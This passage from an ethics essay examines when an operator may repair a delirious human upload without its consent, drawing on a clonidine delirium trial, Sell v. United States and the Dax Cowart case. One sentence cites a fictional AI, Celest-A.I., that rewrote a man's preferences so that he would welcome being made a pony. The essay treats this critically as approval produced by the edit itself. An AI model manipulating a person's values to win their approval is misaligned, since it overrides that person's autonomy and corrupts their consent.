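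Hospitals treat delirium as an emergency and ordinarily don't wait for consent. This reasoning applies poorly to uploads, because the operator can usually pause the simulation, and a paused upload does not suffer or deteriorate. An operator that edits an upload without consent can claim it had no time to wait only if pausing was impossible or dangerous, for example because the computer was failing and the file would not have survived a shutdown.

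A pause gives the operator time to find the cause, consult people who knew Ruth and wait for a better treatment. English law requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to consider whether the person is likely to regain it, and when. But a paused upload will never regain capacity by itself, so someone has to set a date for reviewing the decision. Otherwise an operator could store every difficult upload indefinitely and claim to have harmed none of them.

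How long to wait before repairing an upload depends on how safe the storage is. Suppose a repair has a 70 per cent chance of success today and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years. If there is a 2 per cent risk each year that the operator will lose the file or go out of business, the upload's chance of recovery after waiting is 0.98^5 × 0.9, or about 81 per cent, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 53 per cent, and the operator should repair the upload now. Neither calculation includes what the upload would miss in those five years, which for Ruth's upload includes much of her grandson's childhood.

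### Repairing first and asking afterwards

Medical researchers who study delirium face a similar problem, since the patients they need are the ones least able to agree. *The protocol of the Oslo Study of Clonidine in Elderly Patients with Delirium* (Neerland, Hov and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial of clonidine, an old blood-pressure drug, for 100 older patients with delirium or milder symptoms of it. Patients who could consent would do so in writing. If a patient lacked capacity but was willing to take part, a close relative could consent, by telephone if needed to start treatment quickly. If the patient regained capacity, the researchers would ask as soon as possible for consent to remain in the trial.

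Writers on research ethics often call this deferred consent. The term is a little misleading, because the relative's agreement and the ethics committee's approval allow the trial to begin, and the patient's own consent, when it comes, covers only what happens from then on. A patient who declines can refuse further capsules but can't undo the effects of those already taken, and under the protocol the analysis still includes patients who withdraw. The patient also has to be willing from the start, so a confused person who pushes the capsule away is not enrolled, even if a daughter has agreed.

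An operator could follow the same plan. Someone independent would authorise the smallest adequate repair, and the operator would ask the upload about the repair once the upload could understand the question. But clonidine leaves the body within days, while a repair to an upload may be permanent. An upload asked to consent to staying repaired has little choice if the only alternative is delirium. The operator should offer other options, such as a different repair, a pause, a return to the last healthy backup or permanent shutdown.

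The reason for restoring capacity matters too. In Sell v. United States (2003), the government wanted to medicate Charles Sell, a dentist with a delusional disorder, against his will so that he could stand trial for fraud. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows this only under certain conditions. An important government interest must be at stake. The drugs must be substantially likely to make the defendant competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that significantly interfere with his ability to help his lawyer. Less intrusive methods must be unlikely to work, and the treatment must be medically appropriate. The Court said such cases might be rare. It also told judges to ask first whether there were other grounds for the medication, such as danger to others or a grave risk to the defendant's own health.

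That order of questions suits uploads. An operator that repairs Ruth's upload to relieve its distress is acting like a doctor. If it makes the repair to get a signature on a contract, it is closer to the prosecutor, who needs a competent defendant for his own purposes. The operator should have to justify the repair by the upload's own needs, and should not ask the upload for anything else until someone independent has confirmed that it has recovered.

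The trial and the court case also differ in whether the patient objected. Neerland and colleagues would enrol only willing patients, whereas Sell had refused the drugs. If the delirious upload resists, it may be frightened of the operator rather than the repair, so the operator should first try a pause or a different voice. The upload's resistance should count for less than Daniel's did when he pushed the technician's hand away, because he was resisting the destruction of his brain, whereas the operator may be able to reverse the repair. The upload's resistance should still count against any repair that does more than restore the ability to decide.

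Someone other than the operator needs to make the decision. Written rules are often vague about who that is. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent in Ricaud and Galushko's drafts, 27 demanded due process or something like it without naming anyone to provide it. A permission rule that allows repairs in exceptional cases should name the body that certifies them and require that body to examine the upload, not just the operator's report.

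### When the repairer can choose the answer

There may be several ways to cure the upload, not just one as assumed so far, and they may produce different people. Suppose the operator has three repairs for Ruth's upload, all of which restore its attention and let it pass every test of capacity. One leaves it as wary as Ruth was, another makes it a little more trusting, and the third leaves it slightly tired and inclined to avoid arguments. If the operator then asked to change the upload's tastes, the wary version would refuse, the trusting version would agree, and the tired version would defer to the operator.

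An operator that can predict these answers can get the one it wants by choosing the repair that leads to it. This has the same effect as restarting an upload after each refusal until it agrees, but it leaves no refusals to record. The operator needs to ask only once, and the mind that answers is competent and sincere.

Doctors have a much weaker form of this power, since they cannot adjust a drug until it produces a particular opinion. But antipsychotics, which they commonly give for delirium, can cause sedation and impair thinking, and a sedated patient may agree to things just to be left alone. Neerland and colleagues planned to monitor sedation daily, though for safety rather than because of its effect on consent. The Supreme Court was right to be concerned about side effects in Sell's case, because a treatment that restores competence can still distort how the person uses it.

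The best protection is to set the target for the repair before anyone knows what the repaired upload would decide. The repair should bring the upload as close as possible to its last competent state, according to records and tests from that time. This is a better target than the smallest change that lets it pass a capacity test, which might leave it half-confused and easy to lead. Whoever chooses the repair should have no stake in the upload's later decisions and should not see any predictions about them.

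A recent healthy backup makes it unusually clear what state the operator should restore. If the fault began this morning, returning to last night's backup restores Ruth's upload exactly, and the upload loses one confused day. Few people would object to losing that, although the operator should keep the record in case the upload wants to know what happened. The older the backup, the more the upload loses. If the upload was delirious from its first waking because the scan copied a delirious brain, there is no healthy state to restore, and the operator has to rely on what people know about Ruth.

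Sometimes the records will fit two repairs equally well. An independent person could pick one at random, which would at least stop the operator from steering the result. The upload would then be competent, and its answers to ordinary questions would be its own. But if the other repair would have led it to refuse something serious, its agreement depends on the random choice. The operator should tell it this and let it live with the repair for a while before asking for anything irreversible. Running both versions to compare their answers would be a poor solution, because it would create a second mind merely to check on the first.

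### When later approval counts

If a mind is grateful after an operator changes it without permission, the operator will naturally cite that gratitude in its own defense. The mind's approval may count heavily in the operator's favor or not at all. In the extreme case, an operator could edit an upload to approve of whatever the operator has done, and the upload's gratitude would then be a result of the edit.

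An upload's approval of a change is evidence that the change was good only to the extent that the upload would have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose half of an operator's repairs are good and half are bad, and that uploads approve of 95 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad. About 70 per cent of the approved repairs are then good, so approval is some evidence that a repair was good. If the repairs also make uploads easier to please, so that they approve of 95 per cent of both kinds, only half of the approved repairs are good, the same share as among all repairs. An inspector should therefore ask how often an operator's uploads complain, and treat a complete absence of complaints as a bad sign.

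Approval can still count when the change helped to cause it. A woman who recovers from delirium approves of her treatment partly because the treatment lets her think again. Her approval counts if the treatment restored her ability to judge, but not if it supplied the judgement. If the operator repairs the upload's attention, the upload can assess the repair by values that Ruth held for decades. When Celest-A.I. made Lars enjoy life as a pony, it changed the preference he would use to judge the change, so his later happiness shows only that the edit worked.

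Even well-founded approval may cover less than it seems to. In 1973 an explosion in Texas severely burned a young man, Dax Cowart, and doctors treated him for more than a year although he repeatedly asked them to stop. He later became a lawyer and said he was glad to be alive, but he never accepted that the doctors had been right to override him. Psychiatric patients can have similarly divided views. William Gardner and his colleagues reported in 1999 that about half of the patients who had denied needing hospital on admission said some weeks later that they had needed it, but on the whole they had not become grateful for being coerced. An operator that asks "Are you glad to be well?" will get a yes from people who would answer no to "Should we have asked someone else first?" or "Would you let us do it again?"

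Later approval can't turn an unauthorised change into an authorised one, because the operator acted without knowing what the answer would be. By approving later, the upload can still forgive the operator, permit the change to continue, and provide evidence about what to do for similar uploads. As with Tom's new taste for tax returns, the approval counts only if the upload knows what the operator did and has a real chance to reverse it. The approval counts for more if it lasts for months.

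An upload's disapproval of its repair deserves more weight than its approval. The repair may well have made the upload more contented with its situation, and operators have little reason to make uploads resent them, so an upload that objects does so despite any such influence. The operator should then offer it another repair or a return to an earlier state, and should not respond to the objection by adjusting the upload further.

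None of this would justify letting operators act whenever they predict later approval. Predicting that a mind will approve does not give an operator permission, just as predicting that Ruth would have agreed to upload does not. An operator could also satisfy such a rule easily, since the surest way to make the prediction come true is to edit the mind so that it approves.

Uploads can avoid much of this difficulty by planning for it, as patients do with advance directives. Ruth could have left instructions about repairs before her scan, but it is better to ask the upload during its first lucid days. While it is well, it can say which faults the operator may correct without asking, how much memory it would give up for a cure, how long it would be willing to stay paused, and who should decide if it becomes too confused to answer. It can revise those instructions at any time while it is competent.
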